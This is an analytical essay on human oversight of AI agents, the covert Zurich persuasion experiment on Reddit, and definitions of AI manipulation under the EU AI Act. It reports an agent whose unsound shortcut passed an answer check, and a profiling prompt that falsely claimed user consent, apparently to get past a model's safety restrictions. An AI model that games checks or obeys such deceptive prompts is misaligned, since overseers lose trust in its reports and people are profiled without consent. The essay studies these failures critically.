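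Some overseers who take the blame deserve it and are not in a crumple zone. If the lecturer had an hour for each student, access to their files and clear authority to reverse results, but approved the list unread, the student could fairly blame her. The fairness of the blame depends on whether she could have prevented the harm with the time, information and power she actually had.

### The right number by the wrong method

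Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where a team tests AI agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary laboratory tasks. One task used data from videos of fruit flies moving while a small light turned on and off. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average the results across the group. It produced a tidy file, and its final numbers fell within the team's passing range.

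The team examined how the agent had reached its answer and found that it had skipped the individual averages. It had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed. Suppose five flies walk at 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 millimetres per second. The average is 10, and an agent that looked only at the third fly would get the same answer. It would be badly wrong on the next video if it picked the fastest fly.

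Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. These labels make sense only while the fly is walking, so the agent had to line up the leg data with a separate record of when the fly walked. The programming language Python numbers lists from 0, while MATLAB numbers them from 1. An agent that moves data between them without correcting for this can shift every label by one video frame. The program runs without errors and the graph looks plausible, but each label describes the wrong moment.

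Passi and Singh learned of both failures from the project's lead researcher, and they do not report how often agents made such mistakes. The case of the fly that stood in for the group shows that a bad method can pass a check on the final answer, but specialists whose job was to test agents caught it. Passi and Singh infer that ordinary users will often lack the means to catch such mistakes, which is plausible, though the fieldwork did not test it.

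A study they cite suggests how much work checking can take. Researchers asked a team of five agents which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and anyone checking how they reached their answer would have had to read 7,230 words.

Passi and Singh conclude that an overseer needs four things: knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, observation of what it is doing, control over what it may do, and the ability to intervene in time. They say that the companies that make the agents they observed put most effort into intervention, partly because it is easier to add a confirmation prompt than to give a usable account of what an agent has done. But a user who can't tell that the agent has looked at only one fly has no reason to pause it.

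Controlling an agent also takes work. The laboratory team debated how much of the method to spell out for an agent in advance. Giving it detailed instructions meant doing part of its job, which made its success weaker evidence of its ability, but giving it only the goal and the data left it more room to misread the task. Outside the laboratory, a user who wants to prevent every mistake through better instructions has to foresee the mistakes, and writing the instructions may take her as long as doing the task herself.

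Passi and Singh address their recommendations to builders and deployers. They recommend that builders let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. Passi and Singh warn that an agent's own account of its reasoning can be wrong, so this feature would have to show recorded actions. They also want builders to explain what an agent's settings do, and to choose what to display according to the task and the person. An expert doing high-stakes work may need the full record, while a novice may do better with alerts and a short summary.

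Deployers should adopt an agent only if they get access to logs and the right to an independent assessment. They should define in advance what counts as an incident, including results that look right but rest on an unsound method. They should also name the people who can halt an agent, revoke its passwords or order a rerun, and make this part of their jobs rather than an extra task. Because colleagues may build on an agent's output, teams and whole organisations need their own reviews. Nobody has yet shown that these measures work together, but most address a failure or obstacle that Passi and Singh describe.

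### Whether supervising agents wears people down

Giving the lecturer more time and better tools may not be enough if oversight itself makes her worse at the job. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that it does: "oversight degrades the overseer".

A person who supervises an AI agent has to pursue her own goal, approve the agent's actions, check its output and think ahead about what could go wrong. The agent produces information faster than she can read it, and approval fatigue sets in. Because she does less of the underlying work, she also loses practice and understands less of what is going on, leaving her badly prepared for a rare and serious failure. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation that operators become less ready to take over as machines do more of the work.

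Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies often train or evaluate their systems using signals from users, including their approval of results. Tired people may approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim. If developers count those approvals as successes, training may push agents towards plans that are even easier to approve without careful review.

Their position paper reports no new experiment. It cites studies of skill loss among people who use AI, and interviews with experienced programmers who supervise coding agents. Some of these programmers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said, or that code was correct because it had passed its tests. Busy people take these risky shortcuts too, so they do not prove that anyone has lost an ability. Much of the other evidence concerns people who use AI to write or think, which is different from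 supervising an agent. Mitchell and colleagues themselves call the feedback loop potential. To test their main claim, researchers would need to follow supervisors for months and compare them with similar people who do the same work by hand.

Some of the proposed remedies would be worth trying even if the claim were exaggerated. Developers could group related actions for users to review together, let software check whatever needs no judgement, and have users record their own judgement before they see the agent's. Employers could schedule breaks and rotate people between tasks, including some done without AI. They could also stop rewarding overseers for volume and make sure they do not profit from approving the output.

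Employers could also plant known errors in the output to see whether the overseer notices. The lecturer's department might add a few wrong results to her list and give her a rest when she starts to miss them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may reuse the data to judge performance. People also adapt to whatever their employer measures. If the lecturer knew that the department counted how often she overruled the model, she might overrule a few results just to look attentive.

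Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that better software would solve the problem, arguing that no interface can fully make up for long sessions or an overseer who lacks the right skills. A small field study by Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, supports them on a related point. It followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months as they reviewed anonymised conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students. The tutors had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week.

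The tutors found the work repetitive and doubted that their feedback made any difference. The researchers made six changes to the interface. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review made the work more stimulating, and tutors valued a feature for sharing cases with one another, but their doubts remained. Those doubts were justified, because their feedback was used to update the assistant only once. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before exposing students to changes based on it. This caution was sensible, but the tutors' lack of influence came from how the course was run, which changes to the interface could not fix.

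### Stanford's review of risks to society

An institution can also act before a research team has built anything. American institutional review boards, which are not supposed to weigh long-range effects, often decline to review AI projects that involve no human subjects. In 2020, scholars at Stanford created the Ethics and Society Review to cover risks to people outside a study. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the review's first year.

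The review has power because participating grant programmes do not release money until it is complete. Researchers who apply to one of these programmes must submit a short statement with their proposal. It describes the project's risks to society as a whole, to groups within society and to the rest of the world, then sets out principles for reducing those risks and explains how the project will follow them. At least two members of a faculty panel read each proposal that the programme wants to fund. The panel can suggest changes, ask the researchers to respond or, as a last resort, recommend against funding.

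This happens early enough to change a project, but conference review usually comes too late. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) recounts that in 2021 the AI conference NeurIPS accepted several papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds. By then, the researchers had already done the work.

One of the first proposals was for AI tutoring systems that the team would test online and in schools. The panel asked whether schools might use them to replace teachers, and whose data the systems would learn from. It also noticed that a system rewarded for keeping learners engaged could maximize its reward by concentrating on students who were likely to stay anyway and neglecting those most at risk of dropping out, who are often poorer. A consent form would not protect a student from this, because she could not tell from her own sessions that the system was helping others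 more. The panel approved the project after the researchers agreed to design for classrooms with a teacher present, test the systems with diverse groups and work with experts on educational equity.

In its first year the panel reviewed six large grants and 35 smaller ones. It asked the researchers on all six large projects and ten of the smaller ones for a response, and eventually supported all 41 projects. On 26 of the smaller projects, panellists raised risks that the researchers had not mentioned.

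How much the projects changed is less clear. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% felt the review had influenced their design. The 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 77%, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, so the survey can't show whether most such researchers would agree. Four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a specific change. One said the team might reorganise its whole project around privacy. Everyone surveyed was willing to go through the review again, although 37% of those the panel had not asked to respond would do so only if required.

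Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of this evidence. They relied on self-reports and did not measure the researchers' attitudes beforehand. A few interviewees had chosen the grant programme partly because of the review, so the group may have been unusually interested in ethics. Twelve of the 35 lead researchers did not answer the survey.

Stanford HAI (2024) reported to the US National Science Foundation that by November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth more than $67 million. Bias was a concern in 80% of the projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. The review's own team and their colleagues wrote the report. They say the process influences researchers' current and future work, but their figures cover only the risks that came up, not the changes researchers made or the harms they avoided.

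One of their examples concerns human oversight. Researchers building a decision aid for doctors might promise that it will assist doctors and not replace them. The panel would ask how the design ensures this, and whether doctors might still rely on the tool too much in complicated cases. Green would also want the researchers to provide evidence that doctors can overrule the tool when they should.

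### Why individuals still need a say

Institutions have their own interests. A university wants grants, publications and a good reputation, and 73% of the surveyed researchers agreed that Stanford's review had made public criticism of their project less likely. A team can avoid criticism by making its system safer or by describing it more carefully. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that grant applicants have little incentive to volunteer bad news because funders' criteria mostly concern benefits. In some early statements to the Stanford panel, applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. Bernstein and colleagues responded by requiring applicants to say what they would do about each risk, which makes evasion harder but does not remove the motive for it.

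A committee may also know too little. Stanford's panel drew on nine departments, but in its first year it had no members from the communities the projects would affect. Panellists reviewing a study of sea levels asked how the team would share its findings with nearby indigenous communities. The researcher explained that living near an ice sheet does not necessarily mean a bigger change in sea level, and the panel accepted this. The panel was right to listen, but applicants can also mislead a committee that depends on them to correct it.

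Even a well-informed committee may have little power. At Stanford, the funding programme kept the final decision, and a University of Zurich committee could only advise the researchers who tested AI-written arguments on unsuspecting Reddit users. A committee can also settle for too little. One Stanford team wanted to build sensors that detect stress at work, and recognised that oppressive employers might use them to watch staff. The team eventually promised to explain the system's privacy protections in every paper about the project. The panel thought this was enough for the level of risk, but the promise would not stop an employer from building a version without the protections.

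Supporters of the institutional view can answer some of this by proposing that committees include outsiders, publish their decisions and set binding conditions. Green's public review would also help, because it takes the final decision away from the agency that wants the algorithm. These are good reasons to improve institutions, but they do not justify taking consent or control away from individuals. A worker who can refuse to wear a stress sensor has some protection even if the panel, the funder and her employer have all made a mistake.

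Most defenders of the view accept this. Passi and Singh call users necessary to oversight, and object only to making them responsible for systems not designed for human oversight. When responsibility is shared, the developer can blame the deployer, who can blame the user. An institution that takes on the burden therefore has to name the person accountable for each decision.

Individual choices also give institutions information they would otherwise lack. If a third of students decline to use a chatbot, or lecturers keep reversing the same kind of result, there may be a problem that no committee foresaw. The university can learn this only if students and lecturers are free to make those choices.

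## Can research on people who do not know they are being studied be justified?

People who do not know they are in a study cannot refuse to join it, ask what it is for or drop out. They depend on the judgement of the researchers and of any committee that reviews the plan. Researchers can sometimes justify such a study, because a few covert experiments have exposed wrongs that open ones would have missed. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich ran a covert experiment on the discussion site Reddit. That experiment is much harder to justify, though the team had a real question and a defence worth taking seriously.

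### The experiment on r/changemyview

The researchers wanted to measure how well large language models persuade people in ordinary life. Many earlier experiments had used paid volunteers who knew they were being observed, and the researchers thought this might distort the results. They chose r/changemyview, a forum with almost four million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta", so the forum keeps a public record of which arguments worked.

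*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an anonymous summary by the researchers, describes the procedure. Software discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned the rest to one of three treatments. In the generic treatment, the models received only the post. In the personalised treatment, another model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. The third treatment used a model the researchers had trained on comments that won deltas, so that it would write like a member of the forum. For each post, the system drafted 16 replies and a model chose one through a knockout tournament. An account with an invented name then posted it, typically after about 15 minutes.

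Over four months the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The researchers had commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only the 478 that remained on the forum. Posters gave deltas to 18% of the personalised replies, 17% of the generic ones and 9% of those from the specially trained model. Direct replies by human members earned deltas about 3% of the time.

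The 95% confidence interval was 13% to 25% for the personalised replies and 12% to 23% for the generic ones. The profiling was the most intrusive part of the design, but the experiment did not detect any effect from it.

Many of the comments described invented personal experiences. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape by a 22-year-old woman when he was 15. Another criticised the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

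Reddit later let the forum's moderators release an archive of the comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to classify 1,532 of them and found that 42.9% claimed an identity in the first person. This category includes ordinary professions as well as experiences of abuse, so the figure doesn't show how many comments used invented trauma. The archive also doesn't show which treatment produced each comment.

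The researchers falsely told the model that did the profiling that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", so it need not worry about ethics or privacy. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the prompt. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, think the researchers wrote this to get round the models' safety restrictions. That seems likely, because a model has more reason to refuse to profile a stranger than a volunteer. Whatever the motive, whoever wrote the sentence understood that consent would have made the profiling more acceptable.

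### What the ethics committee advised

The ethics committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences saw the plan in April 2024. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the study was one of four in the application and the only one that involved AI bots. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers went ahead without telling the participants anything, on a forum that banned undisclosed AI comments.

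The Zurich researchers were free to proceed without making the changes the committee asked for, because the committee only gives advice. The university told 404 Media that its assessments "are recommendations that are not legally binding" and that researchers are responsible for their own projects. An American IRB, by contrast, can stop a study under the Common Rule by refusing approval. The Zurich researchers nevertheless wrote in their summary that the committee had approved the study, and few readers would guess from this that it had also asked for changes the team did not make.

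Two further problems weakened the review. The university says the lead researcher left in September 2024 and started the experiment afterwards, when none of its researchers or students were working on it. The moderators complained that the team had first planned arguments that appealed to people's values, then switched to personalised ones without going back to the committee. If the moderators are right, no independent reviewer assessed the profiling.

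The team told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum's members on 26 April. The moderators also filed a complaint with the university. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the faculty's ethics commission replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. But the university considered the risks minimal and the insights important, and thought that suppressing publication would be disproportionate.

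Reddit responded more severely. It had already removed 21 of the 34 accounts that the researchers disclosed, and it then banned the rest. Its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish. The university promised a stricter review process, with the committee coordinating with online communities before an experiment starts. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling, but she had not opened a formal investigation when Swissinfo interviewed her, partly because she did not yet know whether to investigate the university or individuals. Neither Reddit nor the university appears to have announced an outcome since.

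Withholding the results is an imperfect remedy. The moderators asked for it because they feared that publication would encourage imitators. But it could not undo the experiment on the members, and a draft of the findings still circulates without a journal's review.

### Applying the conditions for a waiver

The Common Rule did not govern this study, but its conditions for waiving consent are a fair way to judge it. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, discusses similar conditions in *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, published in Horizons.

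The researchers had a reasonable case that part of their study posed minimal risk. People post on r/changemyview because they want to hear objections, and anyone who argues with strangers online will sometimes be lied to. A study in which software posted plain arguments about teachers' pay would probably expose members to little more risk than they meet in daily life. That reasoning does not cover the invented survivors and counsellors. A member who answered the supposed trauma therapist with a story of his own would have been confiding in software. Hurst thinks this persona alone would probably have taken the study out of the low-risk category, since people do not share traumatic events in everyday life.

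The researchers replied that they had read every comment by hand to make sure it was not harmful. This makes their position worse, because the person who checked the language model's false account of a rape knew that the victim did not exist and let it through. The Decoder reports that one account argued for killing people born with severe disabilities, so the reviewers either missed this comment or had a narrow idea of harm. Hurst doubts that she would have foreseen the invented identities if she had been on the committee, but the researchers could see them before posting the comments.

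No one knows how much harm the experiment caused. The university called the risks minimal, while Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, cited the angry discussion on the forum as evidence that members had been hurt, but neither had measured the harm. Some of the distress must have come from learning about the experiment rather than from the comments themselves. Researchers who owe people the truth afterwards still have to count the distress of learning it as part of the risk.

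The study fails most clearly on rights and welfare. Members were entitled to rely on the forum's ban on undisclosed AI, much as patients can rely on a hospital's promise about how it will use their scans. The researchers admitted breaking the rule and argued that the importance of the topic made this necessary, but the waiver condition has no exception for important topics. *A case for ethical and transparent research experiments* quotes a statement listing the groups that the accounts misrepresented by impersonating them, and people in those groups may have a complaint too. For example, someone who changes his mind about racism because of what an account posing as a Black man told him has acquired false evidence about what Black people think.

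Under the Common Rule, an IRB must also consider whether the team could have done the study without identifiable data. Reddit posts are public and most members use pseudonyms, so the IRB might decide that this condition doesn't apply. If it does, the generic treatment passes easily because it used only the post. The personalised treatment needed personal traits, but researchers can get those by asking volunteers, who will also report their age more accurately than a model can guess it.

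The researchers came closest to meeting the condition that people be told afterwards. They had promised to disclose the study to the community, and they contacted the moderators within weeks of its end. But they did not debrief the participants by telling them what they had done and why. Hurst would also have given each person a chance to withdraw their data. The posters who awarded the 137 deltas had to find out about the study from the moderators' announcement, which some may not have seen.

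On practicability, the researchers said that disclosing the AI "would have rendered the study unfeasible". This may be true of labelling every comment, but it doesn't explain why they could not ask the moderators. Hurst compares the forum to a school, where researchers need the administration's permission before they approach anyone. Moderators are volunteers whom the members did not elect, so their agreement could not replace the members' own, just as a head teacher cannot consent for every family. But they can still refuse to allow a study in a forum they look after. The moderators say that they happily help researchers who approach them in advance, and they have published a list of studies the forum took part in. They would probably have refused this one, but expecting a refusal does not make it impractical to ask.

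### Could willing participants have answered the question?

The argument from necessity often conflates two kinds of secrecy. Researchers may hide a study's purpose from people who have agreed to take part, or they may hide the study itself. Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, psychologists whose work Swissinfo cites, argue that some research on misinformation is impossible without the first kind, because people become suspicious if they know that the information may mislead them. But they think researchers should still tell participants from the start that they are taking part in research. The Zurich team hid the study itself, so it needed to justify the second kind of secrecy.

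Researchers can learn much of what they want to know about AI persuasion from people who know they are being studied. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants gave informed consent and then talked to either a person or an AI without being told which. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), each participant learned the persuader's identity at the end. Researchers can even expose willing people to falsehoods. For *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants agreed to a statement that some information might be inaccurate, and those who heard arguments for a conspiracy theory had to complete a corrective debriefing before they left.

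OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of r/changemyview discussions, without posting on the live forum, and recruited people to judge the replies. This method shows which arguments readers find convincing, though recruited readers have less at stake than people defending their own opinions.

The Zurich researchers could answer that all these settings are artificial. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a study much closer to ordinary life, in which 3,160 registered voters used a chatbot with web search, voice and file uploads for whatever they liked. After four weeks, the chatbot began slipping arguments against some users' views on universal basic income into conversations about jobs or money. It was instructed to do so at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted. As part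 of giving informed consent at the start, everyone had been warned that they might encounter persuasive information, but they did not know which chatbot they had or what it was arguing for.

Velez and colleagues studied people who had agreed to take part, and still found evidence for the Zurich researchers' concern that survey experiments can give a misleading picture of ordinary use. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved participants' opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation in a survey.

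Their design has drawbacks. They invited 4.97 million voters, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. Participants were more likely than voters in the same states to be Democrats and to have voted in recent elections. They also knew they were in a study, which may have put them on guard. Covert research avoids these problems, which is the best scientific argument for it. However, the Zurich sample was also unusual, since it consisted of people who go online to ask strangers to change their minds.

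Velez and colleagues also studied a private assistant, not a public debate in which software poses as a human. Researchers could study such a debate with consent by inviting several thousand people to argue on a copy of the forum for a few months, after telling them that some members might be AI and that everyone would learn which ones at the end. They could vary how prominent the warning was to estimate how much suspicion alters the results. Nobody seems to have run this exact study, so it is uncertain how natural the debates would feel.

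One finding could not have come from a forum of volunteers who knew about the bots. The researchers reported that no member ever raised the concern that AI had written the comments posted for the study. This is useful to know because political campaigns and foreign governments could run the same accounts without telling anyone. But this required far less deception. Undisclosed comments with ordinary arguments would have been enough, without the survivor and counsellor personas or the profiles.

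The experiment was also less informative than it appears from its numbers. Alpert and Adams point out that it could not separate human posters from bots, so its software may sometimes have been persuading bots. A delta records a change of view that a poster chose to acknowledge in public, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. Dominique Sprumont, who chairs the research ethics commission of the Swiss canton of Vaud, told Swissinfo that "bad science is bad ethics". A weak method matters more in covert research because the knowledge it is expected to produce is the whole justification for not asking people for consent.

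A covert study that Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published in 2004 does better on all these points. They sent about 5,000 invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago, and found that applicants with names common among white Americans received about 50% more calls than equally qualified applicants with names common among Black Americans. Like the Zurich researchers, the economists invented people and deceived their subjects. But each employer lost only a few minutes, and employers who had agreed to a test of discrimination would have taken care not to discriminate. Employers also have no legitimate interest in hiding discrimination, whereas members of a debating forum have a legitimate interest in knowing whether the survivor they are talking to is real.

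### Earlier cases: Facebook, Linux and Koko

For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts by friends from the feeds of about 689,000 users to test whether this would change the users' own mood. People who saw fewer cheerful posts wrote slightly less cheerful ones, by around one word in a thousand. When the company published the results with researchers at Cornell University in 2014, it defended itself by citing the data policy that users had accepted. Cornell's IRB had decided that it did not need to review the work because Facebook had collected the data itself.

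The experiment was milder than the Zurich one in some ways, since the posts were real and came from real friends, and Facebook did not break another community's rules. But it involved far more people, some of whom may have been depressed. Facebook later admitted that it had gone about the study the wrong way, and it set up an internal review process for research. The journal added an expression of concern to the article, but American law did not change.

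In 2021, researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted deliberately flawed code to Linux, a widely used operating system, to see whether the volunteers who maintain it would notice. They did not tell the maintainers. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) notes that the case led to calls for new ethics boards in computer science. Like the moderators of r/changemyview, the maintainers were doing unpaid work to keep a shared project trustworthy, and the researchers used that work without asking.

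Koko, a non-profit online peer-support service, ran a test that was less secret than it first seemed. In January 2023 its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that a language model, GPT-3, had helped write messages to about 4,000 people. Recipients rated these messages more highly than ones humans wrote alone. But Morris added that the effect disappeared once people learned a machine was involved, because simulated empathy felt empty, and that Koko had withdrawn the feature.

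Many readers concluded that Koko had experimented on distressed people without their knowledge. Morris replied that the helpers had chosen to use the tool and that the messages carried a note naming the bot. If so, recipients had some information about the software, but a note about who wrote a message does not inform people that they are in a test or let them decline to take part. The episode seems to have changed little outside Koko, but it showed that people can feel wronged by a message that helped them. That is hard to explain if consent only protects people from harm.

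Since the Zurich case, researchers have begun to propose rules for studies of this kind. Sen and colleagues draw on medical challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers to test a vaccine. Researchers running these trials must show that no other method would work, consult the public in proportion to the risk, and limit the danger to third parties. The comparison is mainly useful for showing what the Reddit users lacked, since volunteers in a challenge trial know they will be infected and can leave. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that future guidelines require researchers to disclose AI authorship and consult the community, and forbid them to impersonate people in places meant for debate. No funder or regulator has to follow these proposals.

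### How much protection would asking have given?

A defender of covert research might say that consent protects people less than its supporters think. Nguyen Thanh Tam and colleagues (2015) combined 103 studies of how well participants in clinical trials understood what they had agreed to. About three quarters understood that they could leave at any time, but only about half understood that their treatment would be assigned at random, and roughly 55% could name at least one risk.

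People understand still less when they click through terms online. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch, in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 students to sign up for a social network that did not exist. Its terms required them to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98% missed the clause. This is a strong reason to reject Facebook's original defence, because accepting a data policy is almost no evidence of what a user has authorised.

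Participants' misunderstanding of consent forms is a poor reason not to ask for consent at all. Randomisation and drug risks are hard to explain, but the Zurich researchers only had to explain that some accounts were run by software and that the team would record the replies. Most people would understand that. Even a participant who has misunderstood half of a consent form knows that there is a study, whom to complain to and how to leave. The members of r/changemyview knew none of this until the moderators told them.

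Surveys suggest that many people would want to be asked. Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes (2018) surveyed Twitter users about research on public tweets. Few had known that researchers might use their tweets, and most thought that researchers should not do so without permission. But their answers depended heavily on details such as who was doing the research and what it was about. Survey respondents are also thinking about something they may never otherwise notice, so they probably object more often than people would in practice.

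Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 review which found that only 13.9% of studies using Reddit data mentioned an ethics board or anything similar. Most of those studies presumably involved only reading what people had posted, but even that can upset people. Minna Lyons, a lecturer at Liverpool John Moores University, and her colleagues had ethical approval for an article based on social media posts, but retracted it after complaints from the community they had studied.

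The moderators of r/changemyview are more relaxed about research that only observes people. One of them told Retraction Watch that the Zurich team had crossed a line because it was "actively manipulating members of the subreddit rather than simply observing data".

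## When does influence by an AI system become manipulation?

The software that the Zurich team ran on Reddit posted both invented memories of abuse and ordinary arguments. The researchers used both to try to change people's minds, but only the invented memories seem clearly manipulative. It would not be sensible to forbid all influence, because doctors and friends persuade people every day, and a person who changes her mind after hearing a good argument is exercising her agency. A researcher who must not manipulate participants therefore needs to know how manipulation differs from persuasion, but philosophers disagree about the difference.

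### Three definitions and a health chatbot

Rational persuasion gives someone reasons and leaves her to weigh them. Coercion takes away her options, for example by threatening her. A lot of influence is neither, and Cardiff University's *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* gives the example of a mental health assistant that appeals to social stereotypes to influence its patients. The article warns against calling everything between persuasion and coercion manipulation, because that range is so wide.

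One influential definition requires manipulation to be hidden. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology "to covertly influence another person's decision-making" by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides.

In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Robert Noggle argued that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that apply to them. For example, a belief should fit the evidence, and fear should be in proportion to the danger. A con artist manipulates someone by creating a false belief, and a colleague does it by exaggerating a trivial mistake until someone feels crushing guilt.

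Michael Klenk looks instead at how the influencer chose the method. On his "indifference view", people manipulate when their choice of method is not explained by the aim of revealing reasons to others. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he discusses people who share fake news to show which group they belong to. They need not want anyone to believe a falsehood, but they don't choose the story for its truth. Klenk used to call this indifference "carelessness", but the word wrongly suggested that manipulators are lazy, when many plan with great care.

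Suppose a woman who takes tablets for high blood pressure feels well and wants to stop. A health chatbot tells her that her readings are normal because of the tablets and will probably rise without them. If that is true, neither Susser and colleagues nor Noggle would call it manipulation. For Klenk, it depends on why the chatbot sends this message. If its developers tried fifty messages on thousands of patients and kept whichever led to the most recorded doses, they would have kept a false one if it had worked better, and the patient has received a good reason by luck. Klenk would then call the message manipulative. That is a reasonable judgement of the chatbot, even though the message is true, because she has no grounds for trusting its next one.

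The chatbot could also ask her to imagine her daughter's grief if she had a stroke. This appeal is open, so Susser and colleagues would object only if something else were hidden, such as a profile that marked her as prone to guilt. Klenk disagrees with them in *(Online) manipulation*, arguing that manipulation is sometimes overt, and a blatant guilt trip seems a good example. For Noggle, whether the appeal is manipulative depends on the medical facts. Some fear is fitting if she is at real risk, but if her blood pressure was only slightly raised and a stroke is very unlikely, the chatbot is trying to frighten her more than the danger warrants.

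Or the chatbot might detect that she agrees to almost anything late at night, and save its reminders for then. Even if every reminder were true, Susser and colleagues would call this manipulation, because the chatbot exploits a weakness without her knowledge. Klenk would probably agree, since the late hour does nothing to help her see the reasons. Noggle's account has more trouble classifying this as manipulation, because she may end up with accurate beliefs and an appropriate level of concern. He could reply that being too tired to weigh a decision is itself a fault in her state of mind, but the chatbot only waited for that fault and did not cause it.

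None of these definitions depends on whether the tablets are good for her. A chatbot can manipulate someone for her own benefit, and its developers would then have to argue that the benefit justifies the method. The definitions also require different evidence, so a researcher applying all of them has to find out what the patient knew about the attempt to influence her, whether the messages were accurate and proportionate, and what the developers trained the chatbot to achieve.

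### Whether manipulation needs intent

On Noggle's account, manipulation requires an intention, and the manipulator is judged by his own standards, so someone who sincerely passes on a mistaken belief is not manipulating anyone. It is far from clear that a chatbot has intentions in this sense, or standards of its own. Its developers may not have the relevant intention either. Suppose they set up the training only to increase the number of recorded doses, and the chatbot came to use guilt because patients who felt guilty recorded more. Nobody chose to use guilt, and the developers may not know that the chatbot does.

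Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* suggests a weaker condition, that the influence must not be accidental. Recommender systems and generative AI can meet it. The guilt messages do, because the chatbot sends them as a result of their success with earlier patients. A typing error that happened to frighten someone would not. This condition suits research ethics better, since participants need protection from such messages whether or not anyone planned them. Intent still affects how much blame people deserve, because developers who order guilt trips do something worse than those who fail to read what their chatbot writes.

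### What Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits

EU law does not require intent either. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act prohibits anyone from marketing, putting into service or using certain AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies if the techniques aim at, or result in, appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take one they would not otherwise have taken. That decision must also cause significant harm to them or others, or be reasonably likely to. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Two days later the Commission published non-binding guidelines on it.

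The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* interpret "purposefully" broadly enough to cover a system that picked up manipulative techniques from its training data, or that uses them because people rated it more highly when it did. One example is a wellbeing chatbot that encourages users to exercise too much without resting or drinking water. If a user could foreseeably have a heart attack as a result, and the provider took no suitable precautions, the ban applies even though the provider meant to make people healthier. Incidental manipulative behaviour doesn't count if the provider has taken such precautions.

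Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation and distort their behaviour in a significantly harmful way. The prohibition applies even if the system uses no hidden or deceptive technique. For example, a chatbot that steered people in severe debt towards ruinous loans could break this rule without telling them anything false.

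Most persuasion falls well below these thresholds. The guidelines exclude "lawful persuasion", which Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes as influence that is transparent and respects individual autonomy. Even clear manipulation is outside the ban if it does too little harm. The patient who keeps taking useful tablets after a guilt trip has not suffered the kind of harm the Act requires. If a company selling herbal remedies used the same guilt trip to make her stop taking them, the risk of a stroke could bring its chatbot under the ban.

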